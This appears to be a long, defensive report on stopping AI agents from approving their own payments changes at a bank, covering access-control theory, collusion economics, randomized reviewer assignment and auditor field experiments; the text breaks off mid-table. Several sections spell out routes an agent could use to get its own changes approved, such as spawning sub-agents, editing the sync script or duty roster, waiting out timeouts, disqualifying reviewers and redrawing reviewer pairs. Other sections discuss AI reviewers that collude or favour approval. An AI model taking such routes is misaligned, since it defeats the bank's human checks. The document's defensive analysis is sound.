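1. Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject holds over itself, and so is the machine's current state.
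3. Each move of the machine is a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones.
4. When the machine runs past the end of the tape, a command creates another subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system.

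The fourth step matters most for AI agents, because starting a sub-agent creates a subject. The question becomes decidable if there are no create commands, but it is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can take exponentially long. Capping the number of sub-agents would have a similar effect, because the bank could treat them all as existing from the start. Harrison and colleagues warn that such limits make the question decidable but not easy. They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but considered such systems unrealistic. A command that starts a sub-agent and gives it a permission makes two changes, so it breaks that restriction.

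*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrected two errors in the 1976 paper and questioned its definition of a leak. Under that definition, a right leaks if a command adds it to a cell of the table that lacked it immediately before. If the bank removed Priya from the approver list during her holiday, restoring her afterwards would count as a leak. Tripunitara and Li prefer to compare the table with its starting state, and to allow questions about a particular subject and object, such as whether this AI agent can ever approve payments changes. They prove that this version is undecidable too.

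These results rule out a single algorithm that works for every set of rules, but the bank only has to check its own rules, and it can write them to be easy to check. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, other researchers that same year described a system whose safety they could decide in time proportional to its size.

### Rules about who may assign roles

Company systems usually have a narrower set of commands. An administrator may add someone to a role if that person meets a condition, or remove someone from it. In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues study whether people outside a chosen trusted set can use these commands to reach a state that should never occur. They aim to show administrators precisely whom they are trusting.

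In their example, a bank employee may be a loan officer or a cashier but not both. Adam manages the loan officer role, and Andy manages the cashier role. To move Bob from loan officer to cashier, Adam must remove him from the first role and Andy must add him to the second, so neither administrator can do it alone. But this protection depends on Bob already having one of these roles. Andy alone can make an employee with neither role a cashier. A new account for a sub-agent would likewise have no earlier role to conflict with the one it receives.

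Jha and colleagues show that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, by Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues, shows the same and connects the problem to planning problems in AI. An AI agent looking for a way onto the approver list would be solving a planning problem. Jha and colleagues also identify two restricted cases that software can solve in polynomial time, one of which covers the scheme in Oracle's products.

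They assume, however, that nobody can gain or lose an administrative role. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration*, by Yang, Gofman and colleagues, drops that assumption because it doesn't hold in real organisations. In a university, for example, a department chair may put a lecturer on the admissions committee, whose members may then register students. A check must therefore track other users as well as the person being checked, since one of them may become an administrator and then help. In the worst case, the time for an earlier algorithm grows with 2 to the power of m × u, where u is the number of users and m is the number of roles that some rules require a person to have and others require them to lack. With one such role and 14 accounts, that factor is about 16,000. Adding accounts for ten sub-agents would raise it to about 17 million.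 On a university policy with 150 users, the program failed to finish within six hours for four of eight test questions. Yang and colleagues made the analysis practical for their university policy, partly by working backwards from the goal and discarding every rule that couldn't contribute to it.

The bank can avoid most of this work if it accepts some false alarms. It can treat the AI agent and all its sub-agents as one account, ignore every rule that takes a right away or requires someone to lack a role, and keep adding rights the account could obtain until there are none left to add. This check might report a route that an ignored rule would have blocked, but it won't miss a real one, because without those rules, extra rights never stop a command from running.

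### The bank's permissions as a graph

Here is a small example of who can change what at the bank:

| Party or file | What it can do |
|---|---|
| AI agent | Submit payments changes and start sub-agents |
| New sub-agent | Join the payments-tools team automatically |
| Any member of payments-tools | Edit the sync script and the duty roster |
| Sync script | Write to the live approver list |
| Anyone on the live approver list | Approve payments changes |
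| Duty manager named on the roster | Approve changes after 24 hours |

The bank has deliberately kept the AI agent out of the payments-tools team, so its own permissions look harmless. But the table contains this route:

AI agent → sub-agent → payments-tools → sync script → live approver list → approval

The AI agent starts three sub-agents. The first edits the sync script so that it adds the other two to the approver list, and those two approve the change. In a shorter route, a sub-agent edits the duty roster, names itself duty manager and waits 24 hours.

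The bank should require both control officers to approve any edit to the sync script or the roster. Protecting only the script would leave the route through the roster open. Ending automatic team membership would close both routes to the AI agent and its sub-agents, but not to existing team members. If Tom belonged to payments-tools and also wrote payments code, he could still choose his own reviewers, and so could an AI agent that held his credential. The bank should end automatic membership as well, because new accounts shouldn't gain rights that whoever created them lacks.

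The check is worth repeating whenever someone changes the rules. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) observe that an organisation that can't fully trust everyone who may change permissions has to consider whether each change is safe. Adding one person to payments-tools might look routine but still give the agent a new way to arrange its own approval.

A permission graph leaves out influence that needs no permission, such as a risk rating that affects the choice of reviewers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two graphs, one for who gave authority to whom and another for where information came from and can flow. The second graph would show the AI agent's description feeding into reviewer assignment, even if the first showed no route to the approver list.

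### Escalation as another route to approval

An escalation path gives a change another way to go live, so the bank has to count people on that path too. For each route r, let n(r) be the smallest number of independent parties who can complete it, counting the maker and everything the maker controls as one. The number of parties that the policy really requires is then

k = min n(r), taken over all routes r.

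Adding a route can lower this minimum but never raise it. The bank's routes might look like this:

| Route | Who must act besides the maker | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | Two reviewers | 3 |
| No answer for 24 hours | The duty manager | 2 |
| One reviewer has delegated to the maker's sub-agent | One other reviewer | 2 |
| Both reviewers have delegated to the maker's sub-agents | Nobody | 1 |
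| Emergency release by an engineer, with review afterwards | The engineer | 2 |
| Emergency release of the engineer's own change | Nobody | 1 |

The bank's policy appears to require three parties, but in the worst case one party can satisfy it alone. Requiring five reviewers instead of two would change the first row, but the minimum would still be one.

Timeouts are easy to overlook because nobody performs them. In the framework of Jha and colleagues, each action has a set of initiators, and a group can reach a bad state if it includes everyone needed for each action. A timeout has no initiators, so any group can use it, and an AI agent can do so just by waiting. If the software approves requests automatically after 24 hours, the maker needs nobody else. If the request goes to the duty manager instead, the result of the check depends on whether the bank includes the duty manager in the trusted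 set. The bank should run the check both ways. If a route appears only when the duty manager is untrusted, the protection depends entirely on that person's judgement. The bank could keep the count at three by letting the duty manager assign two fresh reviewers but not approve the change.

**Delegation** is a problem when reviewers can pass the right to approve to anyone. A reviewer, Priya, might delegate her approvals to an AI assistant before a holiday and forget to cancel the arrangement, so the assistant could keep approving on her behalf. Limiting delegates to people already on the approver list would prevent this. The system should also record each approval under the delegate's own name. Otherwise Tom, another approver, could approve once for himself and again for Priya.

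Emergency access is a form of override, but removing it could leave customers unable to make transfers during a failure. The bank could instead narrow it, letting the engineer restore the last approved release but not install new code. Reviewers have already approved that release, so the engineer isn't replacing their judgement. This won't help if the old release contains the fault. For those cases, the bank may have to accept a route that involves fewer people and use it rarely. The bank should at least bar the maker, and any account the maker controls, from using that route.

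### When nobody is eligible

Stricter rules can also leave a request with no one allowed to approve it. Crampton studies whether there are authorised users who could perform every step of a task without breaking its constraints, a problem researchers call workflow satisfiability. Crampton gives an algorithm for this problem and shows how to build the algorithm into the software that controls each step, so that every task that starts can finish.

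Suppose that only three of the bank's ten reviewers understand double payments and that a change to the retry code needs two of them. Priya, one of the three, told the AI agent to write the change, so she can't review it. That leaves Tom and Mei, which is enough until Tom goes on leave. Crampton's question concerns authorised users, and Tom is still authorised while on leave. Resilience is the stronger requirement that the task can still finish when some number of people are absent. If the rules exclude e specialists as makers and a others are away, the bank needs at least 2 + e + a specialists. With e = 1, three specialists cover no absences, and the bank would need five to cover two.

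At the bank, a shortage of reviewers weakens the review as well as delaying it. Because the rule requires two specialists, a change still waiting after 24 hours goes to a duty manager who doesn't understand it. A looser rule that accepted one specialist and one other reviewer might have protected the bank better.

An AI agent could also cause the shortage of reviewers. If everyone who contributes to a change becomes one of its makers, the AI agent could ask Mei for a few lines of code and list her as a co-author, which would disqualify her from reviewing it. This changes no one's permissions, and asking an expert for help looks like good practice. A check like the one Crampton describes could prevent this by blocking any step that would leave too few reviewers, so Mei could answer questions but not contribute code.

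### What recent designs for AI agents rule out

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) states the basic rule in a design for storing documents that AI agents rely on. Under its "authorial separation" rule, only someone other than a draft's author can publish it, so even a person with full reviewing rights can't publish their own version. The server enforces this, so a modified program on the user's side can't bypass it.

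The rule leaves the author some influence over who reviews a document. To find the document's steward, the person responsible for it, ContextNest checks for one assigned to the document, then to its folder, then to one of its tags, and finally to the whole collection. If two tags have stewards, ContextNest uses the steward of the tag that comes first alphabetically. If a document tagged "security" has no steward of its own and none for its folder, an author could therefore move the decision from the security steward to the API steward by adding the tag "api". Each version also records only one author. If an AI agent with reviewing rights wrote most of a document and a colleague then corrected a comma, the colleague would be the author of the new version and the agent could approve it, much as with re-signing.

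The settings also need protection. The list of stewards is a file in the same collection as the documents. Authorial separation is off by default, and one line of configuration turns it on or off. This matters because protection settings ended up switched off at Bashi AI. Sulpovar and colleagues leave other systems to deal with impersonation, and they don't require every program that implements the format to enforce stewardship. For the bank, authorial separation would therefore be one link in the graph, and the steward file, the tags and the configuration line would each need a separate check.

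*L3M* deals more directly with sub-agents by rejecting any request to start one with rights that its parent lacks. It proves that this limit also holds for later generations, except for each ancestor's own branches and mail. If the bank's AI agent has no right to approve payments changes, it can't start a sub-agent that has that right. This closes the route through automatic team membership. But the limit alone doesn't separate duties. An AI agent with the rights to submit and to approve changes could give one right to each of two sub-agents without exceeding the limit, so the bank has to withhold the right to approve from the first AI agent in the tree.

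The proof also covers only the grants that AI agents can record themselves. A person can later give a sub-agent more rights, so an AI agent that can't widen its own rights might still persuade someone to widen them. *L3M* has a permission called "wild", off by default, that allows commands outside the protected environment. An AI agent with this permission could rewrite its own grant with a single command, and the only safeguard would be the review of that command.

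In that review, a second model, smaller by default, judges each risky action. If the two models still disagree after a short exchange, a person decides. If the reviewing model can't be reached, *L3M* treats that as an objection. When no person is present, the system uses a preset answer, which is "no" by default. If someone had changed it to "yes", an AI agent could get an action approved by continuing to disagree with the reviewer until the exchange ended, and the action would then require only one party.

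Limiting each sub-agent to its parent's rights works best when every sub-agent has one parent. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation among AI agents can also branch and merge. Suppose one sub-agent works both for the AI agent that submits payments changes and for an assistant to which Priya has delegated her approvals. The sub-agent now holds the rights to submit and to approve, even though each parent passed on only a right it held. To catch this, the bank would have to check the combined rights of each account, as the k-person policy does.

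*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a more centralised design, which is conceptual and has no experimental results. Only one layer of the system can expand what AI agents may do, provided that intact components have certified the information it receives. At the bank, this would leave fewer places where an AI agent could change the rules. But a component may certify only that a risk rating came from the AI agent, not that the rating is correct.

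## Theories of collusion and the random choice of reviewers

Counting the parties who must act on a change doesn't show whether any of them would refuse a bad one. Economists have studied since the 1980s why supervisors side with the people they supervise and how an employer can stop it. Their remedies mostly use pay and penalties, which work better on people than on AI systems. Choosing reviewers at random works whatever the parties want, but it can send a change to people who don't understand it.

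### Why a supervisor covers for a worker

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes a firm with an employer, a supervisor and a worker. Economists call the employer the "principal" and the worker the "agent", which here doesn't mean an AI agent. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the employer, who can't judge quality directly. Tirole published a later version in 1986. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, credit that version as the first study of bribes in this kind of hierarchy.

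A supervisor on a fixed salary who can't be secretly paid by the worker gains nothing by lying, so the employer can cut the worker's pay when the report shows many faults. If secret payments are possible, the worker will pay the supervisor to leave faults out, and the supervisor loses nothing by agreeing. The reports become worthless, and the employer would do better not to hire a supervisor. Tirole warns that this result is extreme. If the employer later sees evidence of the work's quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that. The bank could likewise check who approved the changes that later caused double payments.

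Tirole thinks most hidden transfers take forms other than money. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their employees. Reviewers who also write code can easily trade favours by quickly approving each other's changes. Tirole adds that long relationships make such deals easier to sustain, and suggests that this is one reason organisations hire consultants and move civil servants between posts. This is also a reason for the bank not to give every change from one AI agent to the same two people, even though they would come to know its work best.

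### The price of an honest report

How much must the employer pay for an honest report? Let W be the worker's stake, meaning what the worker loses if the supervisor reports the truth. The worker will offer up to W to prevent that. Some of the value gets lost on the way, because the two have to hide the payment or make it as a clumsy favour, so the supervisor receives only λW, where λ is the efficiency of side payments. If the employer catches a dishonest supervisor with probability d and imposes a penalty P, the deal is worth λW − dP to the supervisor. An honest report brings a reward R. The supervisor therefore stays honest if R ≥ λW − dP, or

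R + dP ≥ λW

Suppose the stake is 100 and the efficiency of side payments is 0.8. With no chance of detection, the reward must be at least 80. The employer recovers 100 from the worker and keeps 20 after paying the minimum reward. With a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 300, the expected penalty is 30, so a reward of 50 is enough. If side payments lost nothing, an employer who relied on rewards alone would have to pay the full 100.

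*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) shows that punishing the worker more heavily can make matters worse, because it raises the bribe a manager will offer an auditor and therefore the cost of preventing collusion. If the worker in the example also faced a fine of 50 for faulty parts, the stake would rise to 150 and the required reward or expected penalty would rise from 80 to 120. The paper also compares internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but don't collude. An employer can limit the expense by sending the external auditor only some of the time, and these occasional audits supply the d in the formula.

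In Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1989), people the employer doesn't hire provide the outside check. In their model, a regulator might favour the company it regulates, but consumers or journalists can look for proof and ask a court to overrule the decision. Laffont and Tirole also compare regulators who may pay the company public money with regulators who may only set its prices, because how much the company can gain from collusion differs between the two.

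A bank can also reduce the stake. If it judges an AI agent or its developers by the number of changes released, every refusal counts against them. If the bank counted a well-documented refusal as finished work, they would have less reason to look for a lenient reviewer.

### Two supervisors who check each other

A second supervisor can also collude, and a third to watch the second would have the same weakness. Kofman and Lawarrée's 1996 paper avoids this endless chain by making two supervisors report separately. If the reports disagree, the employer rewards the one with evidence and punishes the other. The worker now has to bribe both, so with a stake of 100 the most each can receive is 50. Set the reward and the penalty at 60, and ignore losses in side payments. One supervisor's gains are then:

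| | The other reports honestly | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0 | 60 |
| Lie | −10 | 50 |

Honest reporting pays more in both columns. If the scheme works, the reports never disagree, so the employer pays no rewards and bears only the cost of the second supervisor's time.

To save some of that cost, the employer might send the second supervisor only occasionally. Kofman and Lawarrée find that, under reasonable limits on rewards and penalties, this fails if the employer always or never tells supervisors whether they are first or second. It works if the employer sometimes tells the second supervisor and never tells the worker. A supervisor who knows that someone else has already taken a bribe can collect a sure reward by exposing it, and the worker, who has already paid one bribe, can't afford to match that reward. The bank could copy this by sending some approved changes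 to a third reviewer, only sometimes telling that person that it is a second look, and never telling the maker.

The scheme assumes that supervisors always discover the truth and can prove it, which code reviewers can't do. If Priya finds a double payment that Tom missed, Tom may have been careless, unlucky or dishonest, and a penalty large enough to deter dishonesty would also punish carelessness and bad luck. The scheme also requires that the two supervisors not talk to each other, but ten colleagues on one payments team talk every day, and Kofman and Lawarrée note that repeated dealings make collusion more likely.

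Reviewers can also divide the work. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can limit each one's discretion to do harm, and that competition between them can make collusion easier to prevent. At the bank, Priya could examine the retry code while Tom examined the tests, so neither could approve the whole change alone. But each part would have one reader instead of two. If each reader misses a tenth of the faults, independently of the other, splitting the work raises the share that nobody catches from 1% to 10%.

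### AI reviewers may need no bribe

The condition R + dP ≥ λW assumes that the reviewer wants something the maker can give. An AI reviewer may need no payment because it already favours approval. Suppose the bank has instructed it to keep releases moving, and call the value it places on approval b. The condition becomes

R + dP ≥ λW + b

Even if the maker offers nothing, a reviewer with b = 90 will approve when the reward for refusing is 80 and there is no penalty. The bank also has no obvious way to pay R or impose P, since a bonus or a fine won't influence a program that doesn't value money. It could fine the company that supplies the AI reviewer, or train the model to find faults, but neither is the kind of contract these papers analyse.

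Pairs of AI reviewers raise a further problem if they share weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Two copies of one model that read the same material will often decide the same way. The two supervisors in the table stay honest because each can betray the other, which requires them to make different choices. If they always choose alike, neither can betray the other, and each gets 50 if both lie but nothing if both are honest. So the scheme could fail with the reviewers that are easiest to duplicate. Experiments have begun to measure how alike two copies are in practice.

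Shared context, meaning the text that both models are given, can produce the same result as collusion without either model intending it. If the maker writes in a note that the payments network rejects duplicate transfers, and both reviewers believe it, both will approve code that relies on this. A penalty for dishonesty would not prevent this, because neither reviewer has been dishonest.

A human reviewer can report an attempted deal. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* points out that a worker and supervisor have to talk before they can agree to collude, so their employer can reward the supervisor for reporting what the worker reveals. Knowing this, the worker won't start the conversation. The bank could likewise reward reviewers for reporting an AI agent that asks for leniency, and keep the agent's messages as evidence. This wouldn't work for two models that agree because of their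 training, since they exchange no such messages.

### Making collusion safe only by chance

When reviewers are chosen at random, people who plan to collude can do so safely only by chance, as Clark and Wilson wanted, and nobody needs to know the reviewers' motives. Suppose two of the bank's ten reviewers would approve anything. A maker who knows who they are and can choose the pair always succeeds. If the bank instead picks one of the 45 possible pairs at random, the maker has a 1 in 45 chance of getting those two, or about 2.2%.

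This protection wears off quickly if the maker can draw again. The chance of getting the lenient pair at least once in n fresh draws is

1 − (44/45)ⁿ

Twenty draws give about a 36% chance, and a hundred give about 89%. An AI agent can produce a hundred versions of a change in an afternoon, so the bank must keep the same two reviewers when the agent resubmits. It also has to decide what counts as the same change. Moving a function to another file, splitting the change into three, or withdrawing a request after seeing who received it shouldn't produce a new draw. If a reviewer goes on leave, the bank should replace only that person. The same should apply when a reviewer misses the 24-hour limit, because sending unanswered requests to a new pair would let the maker redraw by waiting.

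Sending a resubmitted change back to the same pair of reviewers doesn't help against a stream of different changes. If an AI agent submits 450 unrelated changes in a week, about ten will still go to the lenient pair. Random selection deters a human fraudster partly because a failed attempt is dangerous for them. If success is worth 100 and every other pair would report the attempt, a penalty of 2.3 is enough to cancel the expected gain. An AI agent that just moves on to its next task after a refusal faces no such penalty, so the bank is protected only by the low odds of any one change reaching the lenient pair. The bank would have to create a penalty, for instance by suspending the AI agent's access after a reviewer finds a serious fault.

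The odds are also worse than 1 in 45, because honest reviewers make mistakes. Suppose each of the other eight independently misses a given fault 10% of the time.

| Pair drawn | Chance of this pair | Chance that the fault gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Both lenient | 1/45 | 100% |
| One lenient, one honest | 16/45 | 10% |
| Both honest | 28/45 | 1% |

Overall, the fault gets through 6.4% of the time. More than half of these failures come from pairs with one lenient reviewer, where the bank is paying for two reviews but effectively getting only one. Random selection therefore complements efforts to find and retrain lenient reviewers. A field experiment in Gujarat similarly combined random assignment of pollution auditors with fixed pay and repeat checks.

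All these figures depend on who is in the pool. If somebody added five fake reviewers to the ten, seven of the 15 would approve anything, and a random draw would pick two of those seven one time in five. Fake reviewers have turned up in academic publishing. The bank must also keep the maker from running, predicting or restarting the program that draws the pair.

### Two reviewers who miss the same fault

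The table assumed that honest reviewers make independent mistakes. To see what happens when they don't, let p be the chance that each misses a particular kind of fault, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Each miss has a variance of p(1 − p), so their covariance is ρp(1 − p), and the chance that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0, the probability that both reviewers miss a fault is 0.01. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, more than five times as high. After the first reviewer has missed a fault, an independent second reviewer catches it 90% of the time, but a correlated one only 45%.

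Nobody has colluded in this case, so rewards for reporting a deal wouldn't help. Drawing the pair at random won't help much either if all ten reviewers rely on the same AI assistant to summarise code. The bank needs some variety in the pool and a pairing rule that takes advantage of it, such as never pairing two people who work from the same model's summary. Conferences that assign thousands of papers to reviewers face a version of this problem.

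### Random assignment that keeps some expertise

A uniform draw has a serious drawback at the bank. Only three reviewers specialize in double payments, so 21 of the 45 possible pairs, or 47%, include no specialist. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, offer a compromise between choosing the best match and choosing at random.

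This method of choosing reviewers at random was designed for computer science conferences, where software normally gives each reviewer–paper pair a match score and picks the assignment with the highest total. Reviewers can affect the scores, for example by bidding for papers they want to review. At least one conference community had found authors and reviewers bidding for each other's papers to get them accepted. Other reviewers bid for papers they want rejected.

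Let S(r, c) be the match score of reviewer r for paper c, and F(r, c) the probability that r gets c. The organisers choose a cap Q(r, c) on that probability. The method then solves a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software handles quickly:

maximise Σ S(r, c) × F(r, c), summed over all reviewers and papers

subject to these limits:

- each F(r, c) lies between 0 and Q(r, c);
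- for each reviewer, the probabilities add up to no more than the number of papers one person may get;
- for each paper, they add up to exactly the number of reviewers it needs.

The solution is a table of probabilities, from which the software still has to draw an actual assignment. It does this by shifting probability around closed loops in the table, because drawing each pairing independently might give one paper five reviewers and another none. Suppose Priya and Tom must take one change each. Priya has a 70% chance of getting change A and a 30% chance of getting B, and Tom has the reverse. The software can raise Priya's chance of A to 100% or lower it to zero, adjusting the other three probabilities to match. It raises her chance with probability 0.7 and lowers it with probability 0.3, so her overall chance of getting A remains 70%. Each shift settles at least one pairing, and the software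 repeats the step until all are settled.

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, covering 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. When they capped the chance of assigning any reviewer to any given paper at 50%, the assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible total score. They then simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one target paper and against all others. Under the usual method, the reviewer with the eighth-best text match for a paper never got it without bidding, but always got it by bidding dishonestly. The cap limited the dishonest bidder's chance of getting the paper to 50%.

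These scores measure how well a reviewer's expertise fits a paper, so we can infer little from the 9.2% about how many more faults would get through. The researchers also could not measure the effect on real manipulation, because nobody knows which reviewers at a past conference were dishonest. The method does not stop reviewers from agreeing to trade favours after they learn their assignments.

A cap on each reviewer's chance of selection can still leave a high chance that two particular reviewers are drawn together. Suppose the bank sorts its ten reviewers into five fixed pairs and draws one pair for each change. Every reviewer has a 20% chance of selection, as in a uniform draw of two reviewers. But if the two lenient reviewers form one of the fixed pairs, they review one change in five together, compared with one in 45 under the uniform draw.

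Jecmen and colleagues therefore also consider limits on pairs of reviewers. No known method always solves the assignment problem quickly for arbitrary limits of this kind, but it becomes manageable if the organisers divide reviewers into groups, such as universities, and the only limit is that two reviewers from the same group cannot share a paper. On the ICLR data with random groups of 15, this rule did not lower the assignment's score any further than the 50% cap already had. Even with three groups of 811, the assignment kept 99.1% of its score under the cap alone. The bank could group reviewers by the AI model they use, which would also address correlated misses, provided at least two groups had the right expertise.

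For a single change with ten reviewers, the bank can set the probability of all 45 pairs directly. Give each specialist a match score of 1 and everyone else 0.4, numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Rule | Expected specialists | Match quality kept | Highest chance for any one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same two specialists | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform draw from all 45 pairs | 0.6 | 58% | 2.2% |
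| No pair above 10%, with the best match otherwise | 1.3 | 79% | 10% |

Under the last rule, each of the three all-specialist pairs has a 10% chance of being chosen, and the 21 pairs with one specialist share the other 70%. Every change then gets at least one reviewer who understands double payments, and any two colluding reviewers have at most a 10% chance of being assigned to it. That seems better for this bank than a uniform draw, although a lone specialist paired with a lenient colleague would still be the only real check.

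### Dividing reviewers into groups

Conference organisers also worry that reviewers will mark down rival papers to help their own. The standard defence is to split the participants in two, let each half review only the other half's work, and rank each half separately. No one's review can then affect the result of their own submission. The split loses some expertise, because the best reviewer for a paper may be in the author's half. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) calculate the size of this loss in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*.

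A random split keeps each ideal pairing if the reviewer and author land in different halves, which happens slightly more than half the time, so the organisers can expect to keep at least half of the best possible match score. A carefully chosen split does better, but not always by much. When each person reviews m submissions, there are cases in which no split can keep more than (m + 1)/(2m + 1) of the best score. This limit is two-thirds for m = 1 and three-fifths for m = 2, and it approaches one-half as m grows. Dhull and colleagues give algorithms that reach this limit in the worst case. On the ICLR 2018 data, the algorithms produced assignments with high expertise.

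Dividing the bank's reviewers into two halves that review each other's changes would do more harm than good. With three specialists, one half would have only one to review every change written by the other half. The bank also has no fixed number of changes it can approve, so reviewers have little reason to mark each other down. The greater danger is that Priya and Tom approve each other's changes, which this split would still allow. Three groups in a ring, with each reviewing the next, would prevent a direct swap but leave even fewer specialists for any one change. Dividing AI systems makes more sense, because the bank could reserve one model for writing code and another for reviewing it without needing more of its scarce specialists.

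### When the submission influences the match

Some conferences responded to dishonest bidding by dropping bids and relying on text matching, in which software compares a submission with each reviewer's past papers. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, showed that text matching is easier to manipulate than these conferences had assumed. Using data from NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference, they found that an author and a reviewer working together could substantially raise the match between them through the material each supplied.

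The manipulation was hard to detect. Researchers who read the altered abstracts complained about coherence or consistency more often than those who read ordinary ones, but ordinary abstracts drew complaints too, so a dishonest author could plausibly deny any manipulation. Hsieh and colleagues told the operator of the affected conference platform, which has since added safeguards that a major AI conference has used.

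The bank has the same weakness if it matches changes to reviewers by comparing descriptions. An AI agent writes the description, and may also have written many of the past changes and comments that make a reviewer look like an expert. It could skew the match unintentionally by reusing phrases from changes that passed easily. Limits on each pair's probability would contain the effect, because even a perfect match score can't lift a pair above its limit, but better scores could still move a pair with a lenient reviewer from almost no chance to the full 10%.

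## Controlled experiments with auditors and with AI agents

The odds of drawing a lenient pair of reviewers depend on how reviewers behave. The figures used so far were illustrative, but experiments and publishing records provide some measured ones. Studies of auditors and journal reviewers show how much it matters who picks the reviewer. Studies of AI models show how AI agents respond to review and how often two models make the same mistake. In these studies, no AI agent picked its own reviewer, so the bank has to combine the two kinds of evidence.

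### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor and could shop around for a lenient one, even though the rules were strict on paper. The state recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), far less than it cost to take the measurements.

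Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator over two years. Their sample had 473 plants. For a randomly selected 233 of them, they changed the audit in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
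- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges made unannounced checks at a sample of these plants too. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported almost 85%. The auditors had falsely passed about 29% of all readings, and they tended to report figures just under the limit, where a regulator was less likely to look closely. Under the new arrangement, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

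Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new scheme had simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. Comparing each firm's reports with the repeat checks showed a difference in the same direction, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

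In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to clean up. Honest reports changed what the plants did because the regulator acted on them. Similarly, a refusal at the bank will do little to improve an AI agent's later changes if the agent can resubmit elsewhere.

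### Which part of the new arrangement worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the bank can't infer from the 80% fall what random assignment would achieve alone. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that the changes depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, repeat checks give the auditor only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. If nobody checks the readings, an assigned auditor can still take a bribe. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even an assigned auditor has a reason to invent the numbers.

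Reported pollution at the treated plants drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend just as the accuracy bonus began. There was no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, although the researchers didn't assign it at random.

The bank can assign AI reviewers at random and have someone recheck a fifth of their approvals, but it has no obvious way to pay them for accuracy. If accuracy pay produced much of the improvement in Gujarat, the bank should expect a smaller improvement from random assignment and rechecks alone.

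Other studies come closer to isolating the choice of auditor. *Realigning Auditors' Accountability* describes a laboratory market in which an independent third party hired auditors at random, explicitly on the investors' behalf. Audit quality was significantly higher than in a market where auditors answered to managers, and it rose further when hiring took each auditor's past accuracy into account. But the experiment changed both who hired the auditors and whom the auditors were told they worked for, so it does not fully isolate the effect of who chose them.

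The result on accuracy suggests that the bank could improve its draw by giving more weight to reviewers who have caught known faults, as long as it still caps the probability of drawing any one pair. But it would need a fair record of each reviewer's accuracy, and an AI agent could distort that record by submitting many easy changes.

In South Korea, regulators appoint auditors for certain companies, typically for one to three years. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* found that these companies made smaller discretionary accruals (accounting adjustments that managers can use to inflate profits) than companies that chose their own auditors. But the regulators didn't select the companies at random, and researchers disagree about whether the rule improves audits.

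### Reviewers whom authors suggest

Scientific journals often ask authors to suggest reviewers, and an editor then decides whether to invite them. This is close to letting an AI agent name two of the bank's ten reviewers while a coordinator makes the final choice. Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, studied 7,965 manuscripts submitted to the neuroscience section of the journal PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review* covers more than 35,000 submissions to 37 of the publisher's own journals between January 2024 and June 2025. The acceptance rates are strikingly similar:

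| Who reviewed the manuscript | PLOS ONE neuroscience | AIP Publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Only reviewers the authors suggested | 89% | 89% |
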